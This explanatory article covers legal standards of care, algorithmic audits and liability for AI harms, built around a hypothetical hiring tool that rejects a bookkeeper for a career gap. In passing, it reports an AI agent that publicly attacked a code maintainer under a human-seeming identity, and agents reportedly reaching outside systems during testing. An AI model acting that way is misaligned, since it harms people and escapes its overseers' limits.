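# Standards of care and algorithmic audits: why they remain rare and miss many sociotechnical harms

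## What standards of care, audits and sociotechnical harms are

A standard of care is the level of caution and competence that a profession, court, regulator or statute sets for people doing a given kind of work. An algorithmic audit is a systematic check of an algorithmic system against a stated claim, expectation or rule. Legislators, lawyers and computer scientists have proposed both to hold the people who build and use automated decision systems accountable for the harm those systems cause. Engineers and doctors worked to standards of care, and accountants audited books, long before automated decision systems existed.

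In a hypothetical case, a regional grocery chain gets forty applications for every clerical job and buys a screening tool from a software vendor. The vendor built the tool by adjusting another company's language model with records of whom earlier customers had hired. The tool scores each applicant, and the chain's recruiters read only the top quarter of applications. A bookkeeper with twelve years' experience misses the cutoff because she spent two years out of work caring for a parent and the tool lowers scores for employment gaps. She would have done the job well, but nobody at the chain reads her application. The vendor is usually called the developer, the organisation that builds the system, and the chain is called the deployer, the organisation that uses it to make decisions.

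### Accountability

The bookkeeper seems to have a grievance, but it is not obvious against whom, or what she could demand. Writers on algorithms often approach this problem through a definition of accountability that the political scientist Mark Bovens developed for the European Union's public bodies. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is whoever the actor must answer to, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office, a professional tribunal or sometimes a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

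The definition is deliberately narrow. If the vendor puts a page about fairness on its website, it informs the public, but no particular person or body can question the vendor about the page or impose consequences for a bad answer. In Bovens's view, a forum needs this kind of transparency, but it does not amount to accountability.

Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences, since one could argue that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, because without it an actor is only volunteering information. He counts bad publicity as a sanction, as well as fines, and the forum does not have to impose the sanction itself. For example, an ombudsman who exposes a failure and leaves parliament to act on it is still a forum. This matters for audits because most auditors cannot punish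 anyone.

Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, draw four questions out of this definition: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. (Bovens's own fourth question is slightly different. He asks why the actor feels compelled to give an account, whether through hierarchy, contract or choice.) For the grocery chain the answers are all open:

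- **Who?** The candidates are the chain, the vendor and the company behind the language model. The accountable party need not be the one that caused the harm, since a forum may pick an actor for its deep pockets or its ability to explain.
- **For what?** It could be one mistaken rejection, or a pattern of rejecting people who have cared for relatives.
- **To whom?** The bookkeeper has a claim, but a regulator, a union or a court might act in her place.
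- **Under which circumstances?** The actor might owe an explanation on request, a yearly report, or a defence at trial.

Cooper and colleagues choose among such answers using the philosopher Joel Feinberg's moral idea that a person is to blame for a harm when that person's faulty action caused it. Those who are to blame almost always belong among the accountable actors, and those they harmed almost always belong in the forum. By that test the bookkeeper belongs in the forum, but she cannot know this because a rejection by software looks the same to an applicant as a rejection in favour of a stronger candidate.

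### Four barriers to accountability

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, had argued in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) that computers were eroding accountability. She named four barriers: many hands, "bugs", the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. Each makes it harder to connect a harm with a person whose faulty action caused it. Cooper and colleagues revisited the barriers to see how machine learning, in which software derives its rules from data, had changed them.

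*Many hands* is the difficulty of finding who is to blame when many people contributed to an outcome. In 1996 these people were managers, teams of engineers writing separate modules, and the makers of other software and hardware on which the system relied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* uses Feinberg's terms to explain that the designer is typically the person at fault, even though the user's act is typically the direct cause of the harm. Machine learning involves more people at every stage. Someone decides what the model should predict, someone else gathers the data, and others choose a type of model, train it, compare versions and monitor the one they release. Many developers also begin with another company's general-purpose model, which many other people helped build.

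Bovens describes how courts often take a shortcut by holding an organisation to account as a single unit and leaving it to sort out its own staff. This works well inside one company but does less for the bookkeeper, who faces three. The vendor can say that the language model was already prejudiced, the model's maker that nobody should have used it for hiring, and the chain that it trusted the vendor. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites work by Jennifer Cobbe and colleagues suggesting that companies may introduce this confusion into their supply chains for strategic reasons. Cooper and colleagues nonetheless regard tracing such harms as a technical challenge that people can meet, not as a limit on what anyone can know.

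The second barrier is the habit of treating *"bugs"* as a natural hazard. Nissenbaum used the word for errors of modelling, design and coding alike. If programmers and their customers agree that every large program has errors, nobody is at fault for any particular one. Better debugging tools can make a once unavoidable error count as careless. But machine learning has also made more errors count as unavoidable, because a statistical model is bound to get some cases wrong, and engineers distrust a model that scores 100% on its test data. A vendor that promises agreement with experienced recruiters in nine cases out of ten can treat the bookkeeper's case as one of the expected disagreements.

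Treating *the computer as scapegoat* means blaming the software instead of the person responsible. Nissenbaum compared it to blaming the bullet for a shooting. The comparison still holds, but Cooper and colleagues point out that the excuse has become more sophisticated. After ProPublica reported racial bias in a criminal risk-assessment tool in 2016, its maker, Northpointe, attributed the finding to a mathematical incompatibility between different measures of fairness, and pointed to a measure that showed no bias. Vendors can also blame chance. Engineers who train the same type of model on the same data in a different order can get models that behave differently. The bookkeeper might have passed under one model and failed under another, and the vendor could call this bad luck, although its own staff chose the training method and which model to sell.

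A vendor can also switch between the two excuses. If a critic says an overall error rate doesn't justify one person's rejection, the vendor can call that rejection a bug, and if the critic disputes that, the vendor can reply that the model is performing exactly to specification.

*Ownership without liability*, the plainest of the four barriers, means that software companies claim strong property rights in their products but disclaim responsibility for what the products do. These disclaimers used to appear in licences printed on the packaging and now appear in terms of service. Cooper and colleagues add that companies invoke trade secrets to keep independent auditors out, and that makers of automated machines blame the human user, as happened in accidents involving Tesla's "Autopilot". The barrier is partly legal, so legislators can lower it. A 2026 Colorado statute prevents developers and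 deployers from using contracts to shift responsibility for discrimination claims, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

Researchers disagree about how hard the barriers to accountability are to remove. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier writers for studying the barriers one at a time and assuming that reform could remove them all. They coded 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, and recorded a link between two conditions when at least three passages described one as producing or strengthening the other. They found eight such links. For instance, a longer supply chain makes a system harder to understand and gives each company in the chain someone else to blame. The researchers also argue that some arrangements make accountability unachievable "regardless of effort", since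 nobody can sue a program, punish it or make it feel remorse.

Their most striking case concerns OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that carries out long tasks with little supervision. One such agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who maintains a widely used programming library, after the volunteer rejected its code. The agent used a human-seeming identity, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it, so the agent was the only visible actor and became the scapegoat.

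The argument is weaker than it sounds. Coded passages are evidence of what scholars and practitioners believe about accountability, not of how often it fails. Cooper and colleagues had already called the barriers interdependent and traced them to how companies produce and sell software, rather than to software itself. Nguyen and colleagues concede that accountability may become possible once the arrangement of actors, systems and institutions changes. A program's inability to bear blame is a good reason to assign blame elsewhere, and in the grocery case three solvent companies could bear it.

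There is also a precedent for lowering a barrier. As Cooper and colleagues observe, computer scientists came to expect developers to look for and correct discriminatory outputs, rather than dismissing such outputs as bugs or as a property of the mathematics.

### Three meanings of "standard of care"

Such an expectation is a standard of care in the first of three senses, a *professional norm*. Among engineers, it describes the conduct and results that colleagues expect of sound work. In machine learning, Cooper and colleagues count dataset annotations, audits, and frameworks for the proper use of data and models among such standards. A norm might require the vendor to test its tool on applicants with career breaks before selling it. The norm gives critics a baseline for showing what the vendor should have done and that it did something else.

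Cooper and colleagues hold that standards of care support accountability but do not guarantee it, and Bovens's definition helps explain why. A professional norm provides a standard for judging conduct, but it does not create a forum, oblige anyone to appear before one, or impose consequences. The vendor could ignore the norm about career breaks without penalty, and its reputation would not suffer because the people who would disapprove will never hear of it. The problem of many hands adds a further difficulty, because an engineer training a general-purpose language model cannot easily know towards whom to exercise care.

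In the *law of negligence* the phrase refers to a test that a court applies after the event. Nolo's *Standard of Care Definition* describes it as the watchfulness, attention, caution and prudence that a reasonable person would exercise in the circumstances. Lawyers distinguish this from the duty of care, which is a legal obligation to meet such a standard towards particular people. The UBC Wiki's *Breach of duty of care* explains that a plaintiff first establishes that the defendant owed a duty, then what standard applied, and then that the defendant's conduct fell below it. The bookkeeper could fail at the first step, since she has no contract with the vendor and has probably never heard of it.

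Professional norms influence the legal standard of care but don't settle it. For professionals, the standard often comes from the practice of others in the same line of work, according to USLegal's *Standard of Care Law and Legal Definition*. But a whole industry can be careless. *Operational Agency* (2026), which proposes a "reasonable AI developer" standard, cites the American rule that tugboat operators had to use available radio receivers to monitor weather warnings, whatever was customary in their trade. English law has traditionally deferred more to the professions. Since *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a doctor who follows a practice accepted by a responsible body of medical opinion has generally had a defence. So if no vendor tests for career breaks, that shared practice might protect this vendor under the English approach, while the American rule might make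 the whole trade negligent.

The third sense is a *statutory duty*, which a legislature writes in advance and an official usually enforces. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to use reasonable care, and it required yearly impact assessments, but it never took effect. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the legislature replaced it in 2026 with a law that begins on January 1, 2027. The new law drops the duty of care and the impact assessments but keeps duties of disclosure and record-keeping. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. In Bovens's terms, the attorney general is the forum, and the bookkeeper can do little more than complain to that office.

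Cooper and colleagues call a party accountable when it steps forward to answer for a harm, and liable when it has to compensate the victim. A party is usually both, but it can be one without the other. Under strict liability, a defendant pays even if nobody has shown that it was at fault, so the court does not need a standard of care. Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability for a range of harms to which many people contribute, because it moves the cost of "bad luck" from the victim to whoever was best placed to prevent the harm. The bookkeeper might then receive money without anyone explaining why the tool rejected her.

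### Audits, documentation and impact assessments

An explanation of that sort has to start from evidence, which audits produce. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) explains that an audit supports accountability by providing information, which a forum must still understand and act on. Auditors can work retrospectively, by examining last year's rejections, or prospectively, by testing how the tool is likely to behave before anyone relies on it.

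*Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classifies audits in the usual way, by the auditor's relation to the organisation under audit. In a *first-party audit*, the organisation examines its own product, as when the vendor's staff test the tool before release. In a *second-party audit*, a paid contractor does the work. A *third-party audit* is done by an independent organisation with no contract with the developer. For example, a university laboratory might send the chain pairs of fictitious applications, identical except that one has a two-year gap, and count how many of each kind the tool advances.

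Other writers use the same words differently. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) notes that some people would call a paid consultant's work a "third-party" audit, although the payment may disqualify it as external oversight. Under the stricter usage, a consultancy that the vendor selects and pays is a second party, even if it markets itself as independent.

Writers also disagree about how much access an auditor needs. In Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box*, Danaé Metaxa, who co-wrote the 2026 book *Auditing AI*, describes an audit as systematically probing a system's outputs without direct access to its internals. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) instead requires formal access for the audits it proposes, and calls for them to end in a determination such as pass or fail. The laboratory's paired applications would count as an audit under the first description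 but not the second.

A *bias audit* compares a system's outcomes between demographic groups. The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool advances, and divides it by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact. Researchers use the term *null compliance* for cases where a law requires audits but outsiders find none for an employer, and cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law or its tool falls outside it.

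*Documentation* is the developers' written record of where a system's data came from, what they tested, which uses they intended and which they advise against. It is not an audit, but without it an auditor has to reconstruct the vendor's choices from the outside. An *impact assessment* is a written study of a system's likely effects on people, usually done before the system goes into use. *A Framework for Assurance Audits* distinguishes it from an external audit because the organisation typically carries it out internally and it need not reach a verdict. Cooper and colleagues see impact assessments as an attempt to supply what standards of care lack, because an assessment can formally set out who is accountable to whom. An assessment would have been the natural time for the grocery chain to ask what happens to people who have cared for a parent.

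### Sociotechnical harm and disparate impact

A bias audit of the tool could easily miss the bookkeeper, because application forms ask about sex and race but not about sick parents. Her case is an example of a *sociotechnical harm*, one that arises from a system together with the institutions and social conditions around it. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023), a review of 172 articles and frameworks, locates such harms in the interplay between technical components and power in society. The code that lowers her score may contain no errors. It hurts her because somebody has to look after the old and the ill, because past employers disliked the resulting gaps, and because the chain used a score to decide whose application a person would read.

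Shelby and colleagues sort harms into five classes, and technical research has long focused mostly on two of them. The bookkeeper's lost chance of a job is an *allocative harm*, the unfair loss of a resource or opportunity. If the tool also labeled people with gaps "low commitment", that would be a *representational harm*, which demeans, stereotypes or erases a group. If every employer in her town had bought the same tool, all of them might turn her away, and no employer would see this *systemic rejection* from its own records.

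*Disparate impact* is a narrower, legal idea. It covers a rule or tool that is neutral on its face but disadvantages a legally protected group without adequate justification. A penalty for employment gaps applies to both sexes, but if more women than men leave work to care for relatives, it will lower women's selection rate, and the chain may have to justify it. A man rejected for the same gap loses just as much, but a disparate impact argument does not help him.

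### Five views and four questions

People who accept all of these definitions still disagree about what anyone should do for the bookkeeper. Some want the law to recognise a duty of care towards people in her position and let the courts enforce it. Others doubt that she would ever learn enough to sue, so they want mandatory audits by independent outsiders with a right to inspect the tool. Defenders of internal audits and written documentation argue that only the vendor's own staff can find the problem before the tool reaches a customer. A more radical school objects that audits and care standards test the tool but don't question the decision to use it for hiring. Opponents of statutory duties and mandatory audits expect the costs of such rules to exceed their benefits.

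Much of the disagreement is about four questions of fact. The first is why audits and duties of care remain rare. Requiring them looks promising if companies avoid them because nobody makes them do otherwise, but may produce little except paperwork if nobody yet knows how to do them well. The second is whether bias audits find the bias they look for, since a clean result from a weak test could leave the bookkeeper worse off than no test. The third concerns harms that fit no existing category, which a court may decline to recognise and an auditor may never think to measure. The fourth is whether audits and lawsuits change what organisations do. Most of the evidence on all four comes from hiring, where the law has required audits and employers have had to publish the results.

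## The case for a duty of care enforced by the courts

The vendor in the grocery case knew its tool better than anyone else did and could have tested it on applicants with career breaks before selling it. It had little reason to, because the test would have cost it money and the harm from skipping it fell on people like the bookkeeper. Supporters of a duty of care want courts to be able to make vendors pay for harm that reasonable care would have prevented. Vendors would then have a financial reason to look for such harm, including kinds that no legislator has thought of.

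A regulator who writes rules for hiring software has to decide in advance what to check, and career breaks might not make the list. A judge can wait for a case and then ask whether the defendant behaved reasonably. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, makes this argument about foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build products for hiring, medicine, programming and much else. Liability rules designed for one kind of product or activity fit such models badly, but the duty to take reasonable care extends to any activity that creates a foreseeable risk of injury. It also applies from the day a technology appears, before any legislature has acted. Ramakrishnan considers negligence the only tort that clearly covers AI developers under existing American law. (A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which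 a court can award damages.)

### The steps of a negligence claim

After showing a duty of care and a breach of it, a claimant must also prove that the breach caused her loss and that the law compensates that kind of loss. English courts also ask whether the loss was foreseeable. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that publishes statements on how English law treats new technology, sees no conceptual reason why these tests cannot apply to AI.

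For physical harm, the *duty* is broad. According to an analysis in Lawfare, a company owes it to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract. A vendor whose software steers forklifts owes a duty to the warehouse workers around them. Courts are much stricter about economic losses like the bookkeeper's. According to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*, English law would require a special relationship in which the vendor had assumed a responsibility towards her. American law also recognises a duty to avoid purely economic or emotional injury only in narrow circumstances.

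If she got past that obstacle, she would have to prove the *breach*. *Operational Agency* proposes looking for evidence in the system's design, such as whether its safeguards were robust and whether a human could oversee it. A company's own safety reports and risk analyses can also prove that it knew of a danger or could have foreseen it. It would help the bookkeeper a great deal if an engineer had asked about career breaks in an email and a manager had replied that there was no time.

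On *causation*, she has to show that she would probably have got the job if the vendor had been careful. The grocer's recruiters read ten of the forty applications. If hers had been among them, her chance might have been one in ten, or one in three given her experience, but a court that requires better than even odds would still reject her claim. The vendor could add that the grocer's decision to read only the top quarter was an intervening act, so the grocer alone should be liable. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that when a user has tricked a model into ignoring its safeguards, the same defence should succeed only if the trick was sophisticated. By that reasoning, the defence should fail here, because the grocer used the tool as the vendor intended.

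The last step is *damage*. Courts readily compensate people for a broken leg or a burned warehouse, but less readily for a lost chance. In *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), an English court let an actress keep £100 for losing the chance to compete for one of twelve stage engagements, but she had a contract with the organiser, whereas the bookkeeper has none with the vendor. An American in her position might do better with a discrimination claim, as in *Mobley v. Workday*, which does not depend on a common-law duty of care.

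### The Hand formula

Courts also need some way of deciding how much care is reasonable. The best-known test comes from the American judge Learned Hand, who had to decide in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) whether a barge owner should have kept someone on board. In Hand's formula, a defendant breaches its duty by omitting a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the burden, or cost, of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

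Suppose that 50,000 people a year apply for jobs through the vendor's tool, that it wrongly rejects 1% of them, and that a test costing $200,000 would reveal the fault in time to correct it. Suppose also that a job is worth $40,000 more to the person who gets it than that person's next best option. With forty applicants for each job, one applicant's chance is worth about $1,000. The expected loss is then

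50,000 × 0.01 × $1,000 = $500,000

which is more than $200,000, so failing to test is a breach.

The result holds even if the estimates are somewhat off. Strictly, a court should compare B with only the loss that the precaution would prevent, since few tests catch everything. This test is worth its price if it prevents at least 40% of the wrongful rejections. If it prevents all of them, it is worth its price as long as a lost chance is worth at least $400.

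But L depends on law as well as economics. If courts don't count a lost chance of a job as a loss, the expected loss is zero, and the vendor may skip even a test that costs one dollar. The rule therefore gives vendors an incentive to prevent only the harms that courts recognize.

An economist might think $500,000 too high even if courts do count lost chances. When the tool rejects the bookkeeper, somebody else gets the job, so society loses less than she does, whereas nobody gained when the barge sank in Hand's case. A judge trying to minimise total harm would subtract the other applicant's gain, but one trying to right the wrong between the bookkeeper and the vendor would ignore it. Ramakrishnan puts justice between the parties at the core of tort law, but mostly argues from total harms and benefits, partly because the gravest risks from AI could affect so many people.

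*The AI Criminal Mastermind* notes that scholars dispute the formula as a definition of negligence. It also warns against assuming that developers can accurately predict benefits when their lawyers will argue that harms were impossible to predict. The vendor may well have told the grocery chain how much recruiters' time the tool would save. If so, it could hardly claim that it had no way to estimate how many good applicants the tool would reject.

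### Custom and the professional standard

The vendor might argue in its defence that none of its competitors tests for career breaks. Hand had already rejected that kind of defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the case behind the tugboat rule. Two tugs without working radio receivers had lost their barges in a storm, and Hand held the owner liable because receivers were cheap and a whole industry can be less careful than it should be. Custom is still useful evidence of which precautions are affordable and which ones competent people consider necessary. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) draws on the case in a proposal for advanced AI that would base assessments of reasonableness on expert knowledge of the potential risks.

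The law holds professionals to a standard that is higher in one respect and more deferential in another. A surgeon must show the skill of a competent surgeon, which is more than the law asks of an ordinary careful person. But the standard also defers to the profession's own customs, as the *Bolam* rule does in England. Choi (2024) explains in *AI Malpractice* that a jury in a malpractice case may ask only whether the professional departed from customary practice in the field, not whether the custom was reasonable. If the law had treated towing as a profession, the owner of the *T.J. Hooper* might well have won.

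Professional status for AI engineers would therefore help the bookkeeper only if competent engineers already tested how their systems treat career breaks, but its supporters hope it would change what engineers customarily do. A Jotwell review of Choi's work suggests that professional status would help people pressing for better design by giving AI ethics principles new weight.

Courts have mostly not held software developers to the professional standard. *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI* (Tobey, 2018) reported that American courts had "almost universally rejected" the idea of software malpractice. One reason is that anybody may write and sell software without a general licence, so no professional body decides who is competent or expels those who are not. Programmers also lack settled practices against which an expert witness could measure a defendant's work. Judges have been reluctant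 to examine how people develop software. *Software As a Profession* (Choi, 2019) describes how courts and legal commentators turned to immunity, strict liability or insurance instead.

Choi would apply the professional standard to an occupation if its members must rely on subjective judgement, that judgement carries a high risk of bad outcomes, and the occupation is vital to society. In Choi's view, conventional software development qualifies, but AI development may not. In 2024 Choi thought that society did not yet depend on AI services, and expected experts in deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, to agree on methods more than conventional programmers do. Strict liability therefore seemed best to Choi for the time being, with a later move to the professional standard or to ordinary reasonable care. The claim that AI is inessential has quickly become outdated, and it was the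 main reason for not waiting to see what customs AI developers settle on.

Courts have not recognised AI engineering as a profession, and Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, wants legislators to make it one. Engineers would need a licence to build commercial AI products, would have to follow technical and ethical standards, and could lose their livelihood for malpractice. Sharma's main example is the rush to build AI tools for COVID-19. Developers produced hundreds within months, some in under four weeks. Later studies found basic errors in training and testing and concluded that none of the tools was ready for real patients, but hospitals were already using some.

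Unlike the bookkeeper, a licensed engineer would answer to a professional tribunal that could hear complaints from the public, which would make it a forum in Bovens's sense. The engineer could also refuse an order to skip a test by pointing to the risk of malpractice. Choi was doubtful about AI malpractice because the field is too young and its experts agree on too little. Sharma replies that this is why the field needs professional institutions. That may be right in the long run, but a licence will certify very little until examiners agree on the answers to the licensing exam.

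### Care standards in banking, medicine and retail

Some industries have written standards of care without first establishing a profession. In 2011 US bank regulators issued guidance on "model risk", the risk of loss from decisions based on faulty or misused statistical models. On April 17, 2026 they replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators. Under the new guidance, a bank should generally validate a model before first using it, compare its outputs with real outcomes, and have experts with enough independence and standing to challenge it. When a bank buys a model, it should learn how the vendor designed it and how well it performs, even if the vendor keeps the code secret. A grocery chain that had followed this advice would have asked its vendor about both design and performance.

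However, the regulators have made the standard weak. They call the guidance unenforceable and promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices. They expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing, so it would probably not cover a hiring tool built on a language model. The regulators also withdrew their 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new guidance defines model risk in terms of "adverse financial consequences", with examples that mostly concern the bank, and it gives a loan applicant no claim if a model rejects her unfairly.

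Medical device rules are stricter, because makers of riskier devices generally need a regulator's permission to sell them. The US Food and Drug Administration sorts devices into classes by risk. Sharma cites an AI system for diagnosing mental disorders, which Britain's National Health Service approved as the equivalent of a Class II, or medium-risk, device. The maker must produce evidence before a patient is harmed, whereas a negligence claim starts afterwards.

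American retailers have no comparable rulebook, but in December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission, or FTC, set out in some detail what it considered careless. It charged the pharmacy chain Rite Aid with failing to take reasonable measures to prevent harm from facial recognition, which the company had used in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. The system generated thousands of false matches, including some with people whom Rite Aid had put on its watchlist for incidents thousands of miles away. Employees followed shoppers, searched them, ordered them out or called the police. According to the FTC, Rite Aid had:

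- never asked either vendor how far it had tested the technology for accuracy
- used blurry images that made false matches more likely
- kept no track of the false-match rate after installing the system
- trained its staff poorly and ignored the added risk to some customers because of their race or gender, although false matches were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian areas

The list resembles a plaintiff's case on breach, but the FTC relied on a statute against unfair business practices, so it didn't have to prove a duty of care to each shopper. The difference matters because much of the harm was humiliation, which negligence law compensates only in narrow circumstances. Rite Aid settled, accepting a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance and agreeing to delete the images and any algorithms it had developed from them. The terms the FTC announced included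 no payments to the shoppers.

A federal judge entered the order on February 26, 2024, according to a later FTC document. Because the case ended in a settlement, no court decided whether the listed failures were unlawful, so other retailers can treat the list as a warning but not as a precedent. The order may now have little practical effect, since Rite Aid returned to bankruptcy and the U.S. Bankruptcy Court (2025) in New Jersey was still handling its case at the end of 2025.

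### Strict liability and the two European directives

The FTC had one obvious defendant, but the bookkeeper has three, and a negligence claim requires her to find out which of them was careless. Under strict liability, she would not have to. Bertolini (2025) recommends strict liability for high-risk AI systems in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament, with a single operator responsible for each system. The victim would know whom to sue, and the operator could try to recover the money from its suppliers, which it can investigate more easily than she can.

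The *AI Liability Directive*, one of two liability laws the European Commission proposed in September 2022, would have kept fault as the basis of a claim but made fault and causation easier to prove. It defined a duty of care as a standard of conduct for avoiding damage to legal interests. *Catastrophic Liability* notes that those interests included fundamental rights as well as life, physical integrity and property. The directive could therefore have helped people in the bookkeeper's position. Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* (2025) gives the example of someone discriminated against by AI in recruitment.

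The member states could not agree on the proposed AI Liability Directive. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it expected to drop the proposal (Verfassungsblog, *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025), and it published a formal notice of withdrawal on October 6, 2025 (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025).

Interest in the idea has since revived. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) links this to incidents in which AI agents reportedly gained access to outside organisations' systems during testing. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability legislation, and a leading centre-right member replied that the EU's AI Act was already a full rulebook. The Commission has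 not made a new proposal.

The European Union did pass the other law, the revised *Product Liability Directive* (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, 2024). It makes a manufacturer liable for damage from a defective product even if nobody was careless, and it covers products that reach the market from December 9, 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Software counts as a product, even when customers use it over the internet, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer.

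Several of the directive's rules address secrecy and the problem of many hands. If two companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from either, and no contract can limit what she is owed. Once her claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court will presume a defect if the defendant refuses or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The defendant can rebut these presumptions, and it is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

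The bookkeeper would gain nothing from this, because the directive compensates only three kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used only for work
- the destruction or corruption of data that the victim does not use for work

The European Union adds in the directive's preamble that pure economic loss, invasions of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that companies selling AI agents under their own brand will therefore have to pay for injuries without proof of fault, but not for money that an agent loses. If the rejection had caused the bookkeeper a medically recognised depression, her damage would be on the list, but she would still have to persuade a court that a tool for sorting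 applications was unsafe and not just unfair. The EU abandoned the separate directive that might have covered her claim.

### Recent arguments about negligence by AI developers

Much of the earlier scholarship on AI favoured strict liability or product liability over negligence. Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that developers do not collect all the benefits of what they release. A model that finds security flaws may protect thousands of companies that never pay for it and also help one criminal. If the developer must pay for all the damage from the crime but earns only a fraction of the benefit, it may withhold a model that does more good than harm. A court applying negligence law can weigh the wider benefits when it decides whether the release was reasonable.

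*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes a middle way, which the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis proposed in 2025. An AI system would be reasonable if it caused less harm than the weighted average of all the people and AI systems that do the same task. Suppose that human recruiters screen 80% of applications and wrongly reject 3% of them, while other tools screen the rest and wrongly reject 1%. The average is 2.6%, so the vendor's tool, which wrongly rejects 1%, passes, although the same error rate was a breach under the Hand formula. With Diamantis's test, a court doesn't have to look inside the model. But the test would excuse a developer for skipping a cheap improvement, and an average can hide that most of the rejected applicants had been caring for relatives.

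*Operational Agency* and *Acting with AI* (2026) look instead at what the developer built. Under the "Reasonable Agent" standard in *Acting with AI*, a developer would have to build in specific features that keep an AI agent's plans in line with its user's, including checks at points where serious harm is foreseeable. A court can establish whether such a feature exists more easily than it can interpret a model's calculations. The standard suits agents that book travel or move money for their users, but it does less for the bookkeeper because she never used the tool that rejected her.

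Ramakrishnan also proposes two changes to negligence law. The first would have courts recognise a duty to take care not to release AI agents that do things which would be torts or crimes if a person did them. At present, if a carelessly built sales agent defrauds a customer, the customer may have no claim against the developer, because the loss is only financial and the law does not treat an AI agent as capable of fraud. The second would let a jury infer carelessness from an agent's behaviour alone, for example when a chatbot encourages a child to commit suicide, much as the European directive presumes a defect from an obvious malfunction. Neither change would clearly help the bookkeeper, since marking down a career break is not a crime or an obvious malfunction.

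Courts have begun to hear such cases but have decided little. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial. A California law now stops defendants from pleading that an AI acted autonomously, which removes one way of blaming the computer. In England, the Jurisdiction Taskforce has concluded that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm down the supply chain, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026). The Taskforce also warns that professionals may be negligent if they fail to use AI where a competent colleague would have.

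The most serious weakness in the case for liability is that it can discourage developers from looking for risks. A plaintiff can use a company's internal safety reports to prove that it knew of a danger, so a company that fears lawsuits has a reason not to write them, or not to run the tests at all. The Hand formula is meant to counter this by treating a failure to test as a breach, but a court can apply it only if someone can estimate a risk that the developer never measured. Ramakrishnan accepts that this effect of liability is perverse, particularly because society relies so heavily on developers to discover what their models can do. Ramakrishnan defends negligence liability at length but concludes that government bodies or neutral outside experts also need the power to check, before any harm occurs, that developers are investigating the risks.

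## The case for mandatory audits by independent outsiders

Even a company that tests its products has a reason to keep bad results to itself. Supporters of mandatory outside audits conclude that outsiders need a legal right to inspect those products. An independent auditor could check how the hiring tool treats career breaks even if nobody at the vendor or the grocery chain wanted to know. If the auditor published the result, the bookkeeper would learn what she could not have found out alone.

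Several auditors have met companies that preferred not to know about problems with their models or data. For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini interviewed Liz O'Sullivan, head of the auditing company Parity, who said that legal teams often believe not knowing about discrimination by their models gives them some protection. An internal auditor at a social media company had heard that anyone who investigated the data would find a problem and then have to fix it.

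Companies sometimes find faults in their own algorithms and act on them. News outlets reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned a prospective hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. But companies seldom publish their internal audits or say whether they followed the recommendations, so outsiders cannot tell whether Amazon's conduct was typical.

### From paired testers to algorithm audits

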